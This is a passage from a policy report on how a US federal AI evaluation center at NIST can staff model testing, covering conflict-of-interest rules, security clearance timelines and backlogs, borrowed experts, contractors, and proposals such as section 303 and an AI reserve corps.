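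People have also left the institute for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had announced the institute's first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed while she was director. Section 207 permits such moves, and Kelly's move does not show that she favored Anthropic. But evaluators who see colleagues take well-paid jobs at developers may hesitate to antagonize those companies.

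Supporters of strict rules worry about this kind of pressure as part of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* connects the Center's June 2025 reorganization with the tech industry's influence on the Trump administration. Ethics rules for evaluators would do little about influence on political leaders, but they could stop a tester with a large stake in one company from shaping the evidence those leaders receive.

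Trade secrets are a stronger argument for strictness at the Center. According to NIST, developers frequently give the Center models with reduced or no safeguards. They do so voluntarily, and a company might well stop if it learned that a tester owned $3 million of a competitor's shares, even if the tester had leaked nothing.

Other agencies have gone further than the general rules. The SEC restricted its employees' ownership of certain sector funds in 2024, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). With OGE's agreement, the Commerce Department could prohibit the Center's staff from owning shares in AI developers. Candidates would know before applying that they had to sell their shares, and officials would no longer have to decide how much each test might affect each rival. But a complete ban would also cover holdings that are unlikely to influence a test, such as $5,000 of Microsoft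 stock.

The argument for flexibility is that a candidate who is already giving up $1.2 million in pay over four years to join the Center may refuse to sell shares that could double in value. Strict rules could leave the Center with evaluators who have no conflicts but have never worked on a leading model. They would depend on the developers to explain these models to them, which is also a form of capture. NIST does not appear to publish the number of candidates who withdraw over their shares, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

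The Center should probably be strict about shares and more flexible about past employment. Evaluators with large shareholdings have a reason to favor the company while they hold the shares, and the tax deferral removes part of the cost of selling. Evaluators who used to work for a developer have knowledge the Center needs, and managers can limit the risk by having someone else make the final judgment. The Center should be stricter when a test could block or delay a former employer's release, because even a fair evaluator would struggle to convince the company's rivals that the result was impartial.

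The Center's careers page, which NIST last updated in September 2026, has no conflict-of-interest policy, and NIST does not appear to have published a separate one for the Center. A two-page policy would help candidates decide whether to apply. It could explain when shares in one developer rule out work on another, how long staff have to sell private shares, and why they should get the tax certificate before selling. NIST could also publish annual counts of recusals and waivers without naming the employees.

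## Getting a recruit vetted and cleared

While ethics officials examine a recruit's investments, security staff start the background check. For jobs that need the deepest investigation, the fastest 90% of cases took almost five months on average from start to finish in early 2026. Many recruits can start unclassified work long before the process ends.

### The stages of vetting

The recruit begins with an online questionnaire. For any sensitive job this is the SF 86, which asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs, along with relatives, foreign contacts and travel. Officials interviewed for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit, said most people finish it in 3 to 10 days. A researcher who has worked in three countries will probably need longer.

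The employing agency handles the next stage, initiation. Its security staff check the form, order the right type of investigation and send the package to the investigators. If they find a mistake, the recruit typically needs another 2 to 5 days to correct it. DCSA officials told GAO that they find errors in 5% of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development said 50%.

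DCSA rejects packages that are incomplete, lack fingerprints or request the wrong investigation. It rejected 2.9% of cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council. NIST could avoid many of these delays by having someone go through the form with the recruit before she submits it.

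DCSA carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, and about two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence agencies, conduct the rest. Investigators check fingerprints, criminal records and credit history, and confirm the recruit's education and past jobs. In a high-tier case they also interview the recruit and people who know her. A case can stall if a former supervisor doesn't return calls, a foreign university is slow to confirm a degree, or a record contradicts the form. DCSA plans to make virtual interviews the default, which should at least reduce the time investigators spend traveling.

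The case then goes to adjudication. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, so Commerce would probably decide the case of an evaluator at the Center, while DCSA decides those of most defense contractors. The adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4 and may ask for more evidence, such as details of a relative's job abroad. If they intend to refuse clearance, Executive Order 12968 entitles the recruit to written reasons and a chance to reply, which can prolong the case considerably.

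Agencies can speed up simple cases with eVetting, a DCSA service that adjudicates them automatically. The council says it saves weeks, and 39 of the planned 68 agencies were using it by mid-2026.

An evaluator who needs intelligence reports must then get SCI approval from someone acting for the head of an intelligence agency. Her employer nominates her, and after approval she attends a security briefing and signs another nondisclosure agreement. The nomination can be slow. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, an industry member complained that problems with SCI nominations had gone unsolved for more than a year. The complaint concerned the military departments, so it may not apply to Commerce.

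Only some people with a TS/SCI clearance take a polygraph test. The CIA and the NSA require their own staff to take one, and an agency may also ask for one before it gives an outsider access to an especially restricted program. Commerce does not appear to publish whether any of the Center's jobs require a polygraph. A recruit who needs one may have to wait for an examiner, and an inconclusive result can mean a second session.

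Vetting continues after the recruit has a clearance. Under continuous vetting, automated checks look for new problems, such as an arrest or a large unpaid debt, and alert security staff. In June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the periodic reinvestigations that this system replaces, with a few exceptions. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025. Some alerts lead to new investigations, which take up time that investigators could spend on recruits' cases.

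### The backlog and what it implies

As DCSA's acting director, Overbaugh (2026) told a House committee in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* that the backlog of investigations had peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018. By September 2024 it had fallen to 259,000 by the council's count, or just over 290,000 by Overbaugh's. It reached about 100,000 in January 2026, which Overbaugh called an all-time low.

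According to the council's figures, the backlog shrank by 97,000 cases between September 2024 and September 2025. DCSA deserves some of the credit, but a federal hiring freeze for much of 2025 probably also reduced the number of new cases.

The backlog then grew in spring 2026, though official reports differ on how much. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000 cases for the third fiscal quarter, up from 101,000 in the second. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives more than 152,000 for the third quarter. The council does not appear to have published a later count.

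The two totals may cover different kinds of cases. Investigations that follow up on continuous-vetting alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. If only the supplement counts them, they would explain most of the 31,000 difference. But the main report also mentions them as a cause of the increase, so this explanation is uncertain. The Performance Accountability Council's figures have differed before. It first put the backlog at the end of 2025 at about 117,000, but its later chart shows 109,000 for the same quarter.

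The supplement also attributes the increase to seasonal hiring, requests from the military, and agencies raising the designations of existing jobs. A recruit to the Center can therefore wait longer because of events unrelated to AI or NIST.

A standard formula from queueing theory, Little's law, gives a rough idea of how much longer:

average wait = cases in the queue ÷ cases completed per day

DCSA conducted about 992,500 investigations in fiscal 2025, according to Overbaugh's figures: 426,400 at the Secret level, 142,800 at the Top Secret level and 423,300 for suitability. That averages about 2,720 per calendar day, the rate used for each backlog in the table.

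| Date | Cases waiting | Average wait at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 | 267 days |
| September 2024 | 259,000 or just over 290,000 | 95 or 107 days |
| January 2026 | About 100,000 | 37 days |
| April to June 2026 | 121,000 or more than 152,000 | 45 or 56 days |

The estimate for 2018 is hypothetical, because a different agency ran the investigations then and completed them at a different rate. The formula also assumes that about as many cases arrive as leave, but DCSA's backlog has been very unstable. For 2026, the table combines a new backlog figure with the previous year's completion rate.

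The formula also gives one average for all cases, from Top Secret investigations to quick checks for low-risk jobs. That helps explain why the 45 days is below the measured averages for both moderate-risk and high-risk investigations. It covers only the investigation, not initiation or adjudication. The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a change. At the 2025 rate, an extra 31,000 cases would add about 11 days to the average wait.

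### Measured waiting times

Published waiting times vary by months, largely because they cover different stages of the process, groups of people and percentages of cases, so the table lists them separately. High-risk cases include those for Top Secret clearances, and moderate-risk cases include those for Secret clearances.

| What the figure measures | Period | Cases counted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
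| High-risk investigation by DCSA | April to June 2026 | All | 82 days |
| High-risk investigation by DCSA | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 days |
| Moderate-risk investigation by DCSA | April to June 2026 | All | 57 days |
| Moderate-risk investigation by DCSA | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 49 days |
| High-risk case from start to finish, all agencies | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days |
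| Moderate-risk case from start to finish, all agencies | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days |
| Contractor's Top Secret clearance from start to finish | Mid-2026 | All | 243 days |
| Contractor's Secret clearance from start to finish | Mid-2026 | All | 197 days |

Congress established the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004, and the Performance Accountability Council switched to counting every case in its report for April to June 2026. The council had not yet switched for start-to-finish times, judging by how it labeled that series a quarter earlier. The supplement's figures for the fastest 90% of investigations, 60 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones, are slightly lower than the main report's.

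High-risk investigations averaged 82 days overall and the fastest 90% averaged 67, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, give or take ten because of rounding. Many AI researchers have studied abroad or have relatives there, and their cases are probably more likely than most to be in that slowest tenth. For them, the 82-day average could be far too low.

Investigations have nevertheless become much faster. For the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, the average investigation fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 in spring 2026. The average for the whole process fell from 220 days in summer 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still above the 75-day target. The council expected no further improvement in the following quarter.

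The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The 243 days for a Top Secret clearance consist of 20 for initiation, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, so faster investigations could remove less than half of the wait. The figures are a poor guide to how long NIST employees will wait, because DCSA adjudicates the contractors' cases and Commerce probably adjudicates its own.

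The newer averages also don't show that contractors' waits have become longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but only for the fastest 90% of cases. The newer averages include slower cases, so they would be higher even if waits hadn't changed.

### GAO's audit of the official figures

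Older comparisons have a more serious problem. In its December 2025 audit, GAO checked the data that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses to oversee clearances. The auditors recalculated summary statistics for April to June 2024 from the case records of seven selected agencies and compared the results with ODNI's.

The agencies were DCSA, the departments of Energy and the Treasury, GSA, the National Capital Planning Commission, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Agency for International Development. Of the 305 statistics GAO examined, 118 were inaccurate and 73 more were incomplete. The timeliness statistics were worse, with 36 of 42 (86%) inaccurate and a third of the 42 off by at least 20%.

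Most of the timeliness errors came from one mistake in how DCSA excluded slow cases. ODNI's rules required DCSA to remove the 10% of cases with the longest total times and calculate every average from the rest. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10% separately for each stage, so a case that was slow in only one stage was left out of that stage's average.

Suppose nine of ten people complete initiation in 20 days and the tenth takes 110, but one of the nine has the longest total time because of a very slow investigation. The correct method excludes the person with the longest total time and gives an average initiation time of 30 days. DCSA's method excluded the 110-day case and would have given 20. In a real example from the audit, ODNI put GSA's average initiation time at 28 days when it should have been 36.

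From fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2024, DCSA used the wrong method to calculate the figures for about 95% of clearances across the government, and the council included the faulty data in its quarterly reports. An apparent slowdown in a stage's average between 2023 and 2025 may therefore be partly due to the correction. The correction does not explain the improvement since summer 2025, because DCSA had already changed its method by then.

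GAO also found that ODNI measured processing time only from when the applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the time needed to fill in the form and correct mistakes, which could add up to 15 days. ODNI planned to include this time starting in fiscal 2026.

The 86% figure can't be applied to all federal clearance statistics, because GAO did not choose the seven agencies at random, looked at only one quarter and could not check whether the case records were accurate. Commerce was not among the seven. Even so, the audit is good evidence against relying on small differences between years. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in July 2026 GAO was still urging ODNI to act on its vetting recommendations.

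### The delayed computer system

Better data and faster transfers between agencies depend on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a Defense Department computer system that is years late. After breaches of OPM's systems in 2015 exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people, the Defense Department took over the technology for background checks. It began building NBIS in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019.

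The department missed that date. DCSA took over the project in October 2020, missed later targets and paused the work in early 2024. It now plans to modernize the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. Czyz reported that the Defense Department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, because DCSA had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project or how likely they were.

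DCSA aims to complete NBIS by the end of fiscal 2027 and the wider vetting reform a year later. The council postponed at least 46% of the NBIS milestones between April 2025 and January 2026, and Overbaugh told Congress that earlier leaders' assessment of the agency's progress had been "too rosy." An evaluator who applies in early 2027 will probably see few of the benefits.

### Starting before vetting is complete

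A preliminary determination is the best way to shorten the wait without changing who gets the job. Officials look at the questionnaire, the fingerprint results and a few other checks that are especially likely to reveal a problem. If these are clean, the recruit can start work while the full investigation continues. Between April and June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones.

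The council estimates that about 80% of recruits can start before the final decision. The data are limited because agencies have to collect them by hand and use different methods. Only about half of agencies had responded in the previous quarter, and those that track these decisions may also be the fastest to make them.

A preliminary determination does not permit access to classified information. For a sensitive job, NIST would probably also need the emergency waiver, which is not available for special-sensitive jobs. A recruit with a complicated history may not pass the early check, but that would only mean that officials wanted to see the full investigation first, not that she had failed vetting.

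An interim clearance goes further and gives temporary access to classified information. The job-board article *Interim Security Clearance* explains that the official term is now "temporary eligibility," which can apply at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. DCSA is expanding interim clearances at the Secret level by using automated rules to identify eligible people. With an interim Secret clearance, a biology evaluator could read a Secret threat assessment before her investigation ended, but a cyber evaluator who needed intercepted messages would still have to wait for SCI approval.

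The government takes some risk with each early start, because an investigator may find a serious problem after the recruit has seen the Center's tests and perhaps a developer's unreleased model. NIST can limit the damage by giving new recruits only open-source models and public test problems until the main checks come back. With that limit, the risk seems worth taking for several months of extra work.

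### Recruits with existing clearances

NIST can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone another agency has already vetted. Under reciprocity, or transfer of trust, the new employer accepts the existing decision if the new job is at the same level or lower. A specialist with a Secret clearance would need a further investigation for a Top Secret job.

Within the Defense Department, such transfers took up to two days in spring 2026. That may not hold for a move from the NSA to NIST, for which the council has no comparable data. GAO reported in 2024 that ODNI lacked reliable figures on how often agencies accept each other's decisions. DCSA is merging vetting records into one database, which should make it easier for agencies to find and accept them. It expected to close the main gaps in that database by September 2026.

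Continuous vetting can also delay a transfer, because a cleared employee with an unresolved alert may have to wait until someone settles it before moving to a new job. Contractors told DCSA that they had no reliable estimate of how long this takes, according to ClearanceJobs. A manager at the Center should ask about open alerts before promising a cleared recruit a quick start.

Speed is a weaker reason to insist on cleared applicants than it was in 2025. The average high-risk investigation now takes less than three months, and a recruit can work under a preliminary determination for much of that time. That strengthens the case for dropping the "current TS/SCI" requirement for recruits who do not need to read intelligence immediately.

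### AI-assisted checks

DCSA also hopes to use AI to speed up vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes an agency official as saying that AI could make "little tiny decisions" in a case and then pass the results to a person. The "months to hours" claim applies to parts of the process, not to a complete investigation.

AI could plausibly compare a questionnaire with public records in minutes and flag a missing address. It would help less when a court clerk takes three weeks to answer, or when an adjudicator needs to judge how much pressure a foreign government could put on a recruit's parents. DCSA would also need to check whether the AI flags foreign names or unusual careers too often, since the extra flags would delay cases that are already likely to be slow.

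### Recruits waiting at CISA

In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's critical computer systems, had about 250 people who had been screened and hired but were still waiting for clearances. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, gave reporters the figure, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026).

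The agency had shrunk from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said it needed 2,800. The 250 recruits would fill about 40% of that shortfall. Two months later, Mullin could not tell a House hearing how many fully onboarded employees the agency had, according to a Democratic congressman's statement relayed in Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026).

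If each of the 250 waited 148 days, the start-to-finish average for high-risk jobs, CISA would lose about 100 years of staff time. If they each started after 24 days, it would lose about 16 years. The calculation is only illustrative, because Andersen did not say how long the recruits had waited or what level of clearance they needed. Some of their jobs may also involve so much classified material that starting early would achieve little.

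The Center can probably cope with such waits better than CISA, because a new evaluator has plenty of unclassified testing to do.

### A timeline for one evaluator

Suppose a cyber researcher who has never held a clearance accepts a tentative offer from NIST on January 4, 2027. She will eventually need SCI access, but NIST first gives her a critical-sensitive job and uses the emergency waiver to let her start early. NIST raises the job to special-sensitive after she has a Top Secret clearance. Both levels require the same high-tier investigation, so the change should not require a new investigation.

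| Step | Average investigation | Slow investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | January 4 | January 4 |
| Submits the SF 86 | January 14 | January 14 |
| Investigation begins | February 3 | February 3 |
| Starts unclassified testing | March 1 | March 1 |
| Investigation ends | April 26 | September 8 |
| Receives a Top Secret clearance | June 7 | October 20 |
| Gets SCI access | July 7 | November 19 |

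The recruit takes 10 days to complete the questionnaire, and initiation takes another 20 days, the average for contractors. The preliminary determination comes 24 days after the investigation begins, and she starts work the following Monday. The investigation takes either 82 days, the average for all high-risk cases, or 217 days, the estimate for the slowest tenth.

The times for the remaining steps are guesses, because Commerce does not appear to publish them. The table uses six weeks for adjudication and 30 days for SCI approval. If adjudication instead took 126 days, the figure for contractors, the recruit whose investigation took the average time would get her clearance on August 30 and SCI access on September 29.

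In the average case, she does about 18 weeks of unclassified work before her first intelligence report. With the slow investigation, she would do almost nine months of it, and NIST would need a cleared colleague to handle the intelligence. Her preliminary determination might also come late or not at all, since whatever slowed the investigation could show up in the early checks.

If NIST could not justify the waiver, she would be unable to start work until at least June 7, even if her investigation took no longer than average. That would be five months after she accepted the offer, and she might well have taken another job by then.

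## Using people who are not federal employees

A recruit who needs to read intelligence reports may wait six months for access. Instead of hiring someone new, the Center can borrow an NSA analyst who has similar skills and already has access. It can also use employees of a national laboratory, university, nonprofit or contractor without putting them on the federal payroll.

### Staff from other agencies and the national laboratories

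The Center borrows outside expertise mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members lend specialists and technical infrastructure, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. The founding members included ten Energy Department laboratories.

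One of the ten, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sent a psychologist and the head of its generative AI investment, according to PNNL (2024). Both apparently kept their jobs at the laboratory, so the Center probably gets only part of their time.

A detail is a full-time loan of an employee from one agency to another. The employee usually stays on the home agency's payroll, takes daily direction from the borrowing agency and keeps an existing clearance. Many scientists at the national laboratories hold Q clearances, so the Center could send a laboratory a model's answers on nuclear weapons design and get back an unclassified score, without any Center staff seeing classified information.

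An organization that lends staff to the Center can recall them, and the Center can also lose its own staff to loans. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters. If they stayed on NIST's payroll, the Center would be paying for people it no longer directed.

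### IPA assignments, guest researchers and fellows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or a federally funded research center. The person must have worked for that organization for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it once for up to two more.

The agency and the assignee's home employer negotiate who pays. For example, a university could keep paying a professor $260,000 a year while NIST reimbursed all, part or none of it. A foundation can also give the university the money. An IPA assignee can lead a project and assign work, but cannot formally supervise federal employees. LawAI notes that the conflict-of-interest rules and the limits on later jobs generally apply to assignees as well as federal employees.

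For-profit companies cannot lend staff on IPA assignments, even if they are public benefit corporations like Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could probably lend its evaluators. OpenAI's eligibility is unclear because it combines a nonprofit with a business.

NIST also offers guest researcher arrangements at the Center but does not appear to publish their terms on pay, access or ethics. Private fellowships are another source of staff. *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) advertised one-year, full-time places in federal offices for experienced AI and cybersecurity specialists, with a competitive salary and relocation help. A fellow's duties and restrictions depend on the route the agency uses, because "fellow" is not a legal category. A fellow on an IPA assignment follows the IPA rules, while one appointed under Schedule A's fellowship provision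 is a federal employee for up to four years.

### Contractors and research partners

When an agency hires a contractor, it buys a service, and the contractor supervises its own staff. LawAI reports that choosing a vendor under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. Agencies can also sign an open-ended contract in advance and order work as they need it. Placing each order then takes a few weeks to two months.

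The Center also works with research partners under cooperative research agreements, which allow the government to contribute staff, equipment and data, but not money. NIST (2026) lists METR, Scale, RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and several universities among the partners, along with more than 290 organizations in a consortium. Some partners let the Center use private benchmarks, which are valuable because developers have not trained their models on the questions.

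The table gives the usual terms. Individual agreements differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who supervises | Classified access | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from another agency | Home agency, sometimes with repayment | The Center, day to day | Existing clearance, where the work requires it | Same as for the Center's employees |
| National laboratory work | Energy Department or the agency ordering the work | The laboratory | Often through a Q or L clearance | The laboratory's contract and policies |
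| IPA assignment | Lender, agency or both | The Center | Possible after vetting | Generally the same as for employees |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution | A NIST host | Depends on the project | The agreement and NIST's policies |
| Privately funded fellow | Sponsor, often through a lender | The host office | Possible after vetting | Depends on the legal route |
| Contractor | The agency pays the company | The company | Possible if the contract requires it | Contract terms and rules on company conflicts |
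| Research partner | Each side pays its own staff | Each side | Usually none | The agreement |

The criminal conflict-of-interest ban in section 208 generally does not apply to contractors' staff. A contractor's employee could therefore own shares in a developer and help test its models unless the contract forbade it. The Center should prohibit this in its contracts and agreements.

### What outsiders may not decide

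Federal contracting rules reserve "inherently governmental functions" for federal officials. These functions involve exercising discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf, and generally do not include gathering facts or giving advice.

Suppose a contractor finds that novices complete 40% of the steps in a dangerous chemistry task with a model's help and 25% without it. Measuring that difference is fact-gathering, but an official has to judge whether 15 percentage points is enough to warn the White House.

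Many of the choices in between are harder to classify. The contractor may have thrown out test runs in which a tool broke, or counted a half-correct answer as a success, and either choice could turn 15 points into 5. LawAI thinks that assessing a model's abilities in a crisis is probably not an inherently governmental function but could be "closely associated" with one. Contractors may do closely associated work if the agency has employees who can evaluate it and come up with alternatives.

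This condition matters a lot at a small unit. If the Center's only chemistry evaluator has left, an official can still sign the contractor's report, but nobody at the Center can tell whether the 15 points are real, so in practice the contractor has made the decision. The developer also has reason to object, since a company it never agreed to work with has effectively judged its model.

The Center's work with Scale on DualChem is a good example of how to divide the labor. The government chose chemistry, and Scale produced 600 questions with expert help and tested about 30 models on them, according to FedScoop. The models were right about half the time and often answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's head of policy said the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

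Scale also has potential conflicts of interest. It would like to build more tests for the government, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought about 49% of the company in 2025. It seems fine for Scale's staff to write questions if the Center's chemists check them, but giving the staff an unreleased model from one of Meta's competitors would be much harder to defend.

### The dispute over donors and borrowed staff

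*Billionaire-backed Horizon AI fellowship network embeds advisers across US government* (Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) reported that the Horizon Fellowship had placed staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks with money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The article alleged that the fellows pushed the risk of an AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda at the expense of problems such as bias and privacy, and that this helped large AI companies with ties to the network.

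In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked agencies for information about anyone they had brought in through the IPA to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). His letter to the head of the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites the Politico article. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* reports his argument that agencies could not have completed all the order's tasks without such people. He inferred this from the workload and wrote to the agencies to find out whether it was true.

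The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces the IPA assignment of Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and made public in April 2026. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had joined the White House and brought Buchanan in from CSET.

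CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

The same documents weaken the charge that donors paid for Buchanan's government work, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his salary and benefits. According to the article itself, such ties do not show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He added that President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts.

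The documents show a chain of connections, but no instruction from a donor or payment for a policy. An assignee who expects to return to a donor-funded center still has a reason to keep the donor happy, even if taxpayers pay the assignee's salary for two years. The conflict-of-interest law largely does not cover this incentive, because it treats the interests of the assignee's university as the assignee's own, but not the investments of the university's donors.

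In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity may have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Buchanan worked on policy, but an evaluator has less freedom to favor a company when colleagues can rerun the test. The Center will still find it hard to avoid such ties, because few nonprofits understand advanced models. Matheny now runs RAND, one of the Center's research partners. The Center could reduce the risk by asking each organization that lends staff to name its largest donors and any stakes those donors hold in AI developers, and by keeping that organization's staff off tests of those developers' models.

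### Certifications and audits under section 303

Section 303 of S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill that would also double NIST's places for critical technical experts, would set new rules for "temporary fellows." It defines them as fellows, contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee.

Before a fellow did any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would both have to sign a certification that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. The agency head would have 30 days to send a copy to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

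Each year, the agency's inspector general would also audit how many fellows the agency used, who paid them, what they did, which legal authority the agency relied on and whether everyone followed the certification rule. The agency head would have to send the findings to the same committees within 30 days.

The audit is more useful than the certification. In 2024, Cruz had to ask agencies one by one about their borrowed staff, and an annual list of who pays those staff would provide much of that information. The certification only records a promise, so it would not help an evaluator who was unsure whether choosing a scoring threshold counted as an inherently governmental function.

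The definition also has a gap. An agency can bring in an IPA assignee by "appointment," which makes the person a temporary federal employee, or by "detail," which often does not. Section 303 would cover a professor on detail but apparently not one appointed to the same job, even if the same donor funded the university. An agency could avoid the paperwork by appointing people instead. Congress could close the gap by covering every IPA assignee and anyone whose pay comes partly from outside the government.

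The paperwork could also be heavy. If Commerce counts as the agency, its Secretary might have to sign for each of a contractor's 30 testers. Letting the Secretary delegate the signature would solve this without weakening the audit.

### LawAI's reserve of vetted experts

LawAI's November 2025 study covers emergencies, such as a model that escapes its developer's control or helps with an attack on the power grid. It argues that most people who understand such problems work outside government, and identifies four barriers to bringing them in quickly: clearances, conflict-of-interest rules, overstretched hiring staff, and employers who may not want to give up their experts during a crisis. For example, an employer that lends someone to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) can end the assignment at any time.

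LawAI's estimate that even expedited hiring takes three to six months is less certain than it looks. It combines a figure for IPA assignments from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, with the group's view that Schedule A hiring takes about as long. LawAI itself thinks an agency might make a short emergency appointment within days or a couple of weeks. But such an appointment would not give the expert a clearance.

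Its main remedy is a National AI Reserve Corps, which would recruit experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centers, get them security clearances before they are needed, and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. As special government employees, they could still collect their usual salaries.

LawAI suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host the corps. LawAI worries that the Center is too small and has too little experience with crises. Several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to join a program run by Homeland Security.

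The cost is manageable, at roughly $2 million for the first year, not counting travel or any emergency. Clearing 100 reservists at $5,000 each would cost $500,000. Paying them for six days of exercises a year, at the rate of a $197,200 salary, would add about $455,000. An office of five people earning $160,000 each would cost about $1.1 million with benefits. For the same $2 million, the Center could employ nine more full-time evaluators on salaries of $160,000.

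Keeping the clearances usable would be harder. The 24-month limit on unused contractor clearances, or a similar rule, could apply to a reservist who had not been called up, so the exercises would need to include real classified material. Someone would also have to resolve alerts from continuous vetting, and an agency might take weeks or months to accept a clearance granted by another. The lead agency should get the others to agree in advance to accept its clearances.

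Conflicts of interest are the most serious weakness. Section 208 still applies to special government employees, and their outside employer's interests count as their own. Suppose the corps has ten people from each of five developers, and one developer's model causes the emergency. That developer's ten employees, who know the model best, would have to stay out of most of the government's response. Ethics officials might exclude the other 40 as well if the emergency could send customers to their employers.

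The company can still send its own engineers to explain the model to officials without having them join a reserve, so the corps would be most useful for people with no employer in the industry. I would start with 15 or 20 experts from universities, nonprofits and the national laboratories. LawAI points out that agencies can sign IPA agreements for as-needed work before a crisis, so much of this would not require a new law.

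Clearances have become faster since LawAI estimated that TS/SCI takes six months to more than a year. In early 2026, the fastest 90% of high-risk cases averaged 148 days, not counting SCI approval. That is still far too slow for a week-long crisis. But for the Center's ordinary work, nine permanent evaluators would be more useful than 100 people on call, because companies release new models every few weeks.

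### Which tasks to lend out

The Center can safely give outsiders work that an employee can check afterward. Outside biologists can write test questions and grade answers, contractors can build test environments, and a university group can study how best to estimate error margins. Borrowed hackers are useful for a few weeks before a major release, when the cyber team has more models to test than it can handle. Questions that require knowledge of nuclear secrets should go to the laboratories, since the Center would rarely need its own specialist.

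Permanent staff should decide what to test, control access to unreleased models, set the thresholds for concern and sign the final assessment. They should also deal with developers, who need to know that the person receiving their model will not be working for a competitor in six months.

An IPA assignee, such as a professor on a two-year assignment, can lead a project and learn the Center's methods well, but may leave halfway through a series of tests. The Center should pair each assignee with an employee who can run the same test alone, and have that employee do so at least once before the assignment ends.

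## The 2023–2024 AI talent surge and its successors

The Center has hired too few people to show how well the federal hiring tools work. The Biden administration tried most of them at once across the government in its National AI Talent Surge, which brought in a little over 250 people in its first year. The Trump administration's successor program, the US Tech Force, had about 500 people at work after eleven months. The government does not appear to have published how many recruits from either program test advanced models.

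### What Executive Order 14110 required

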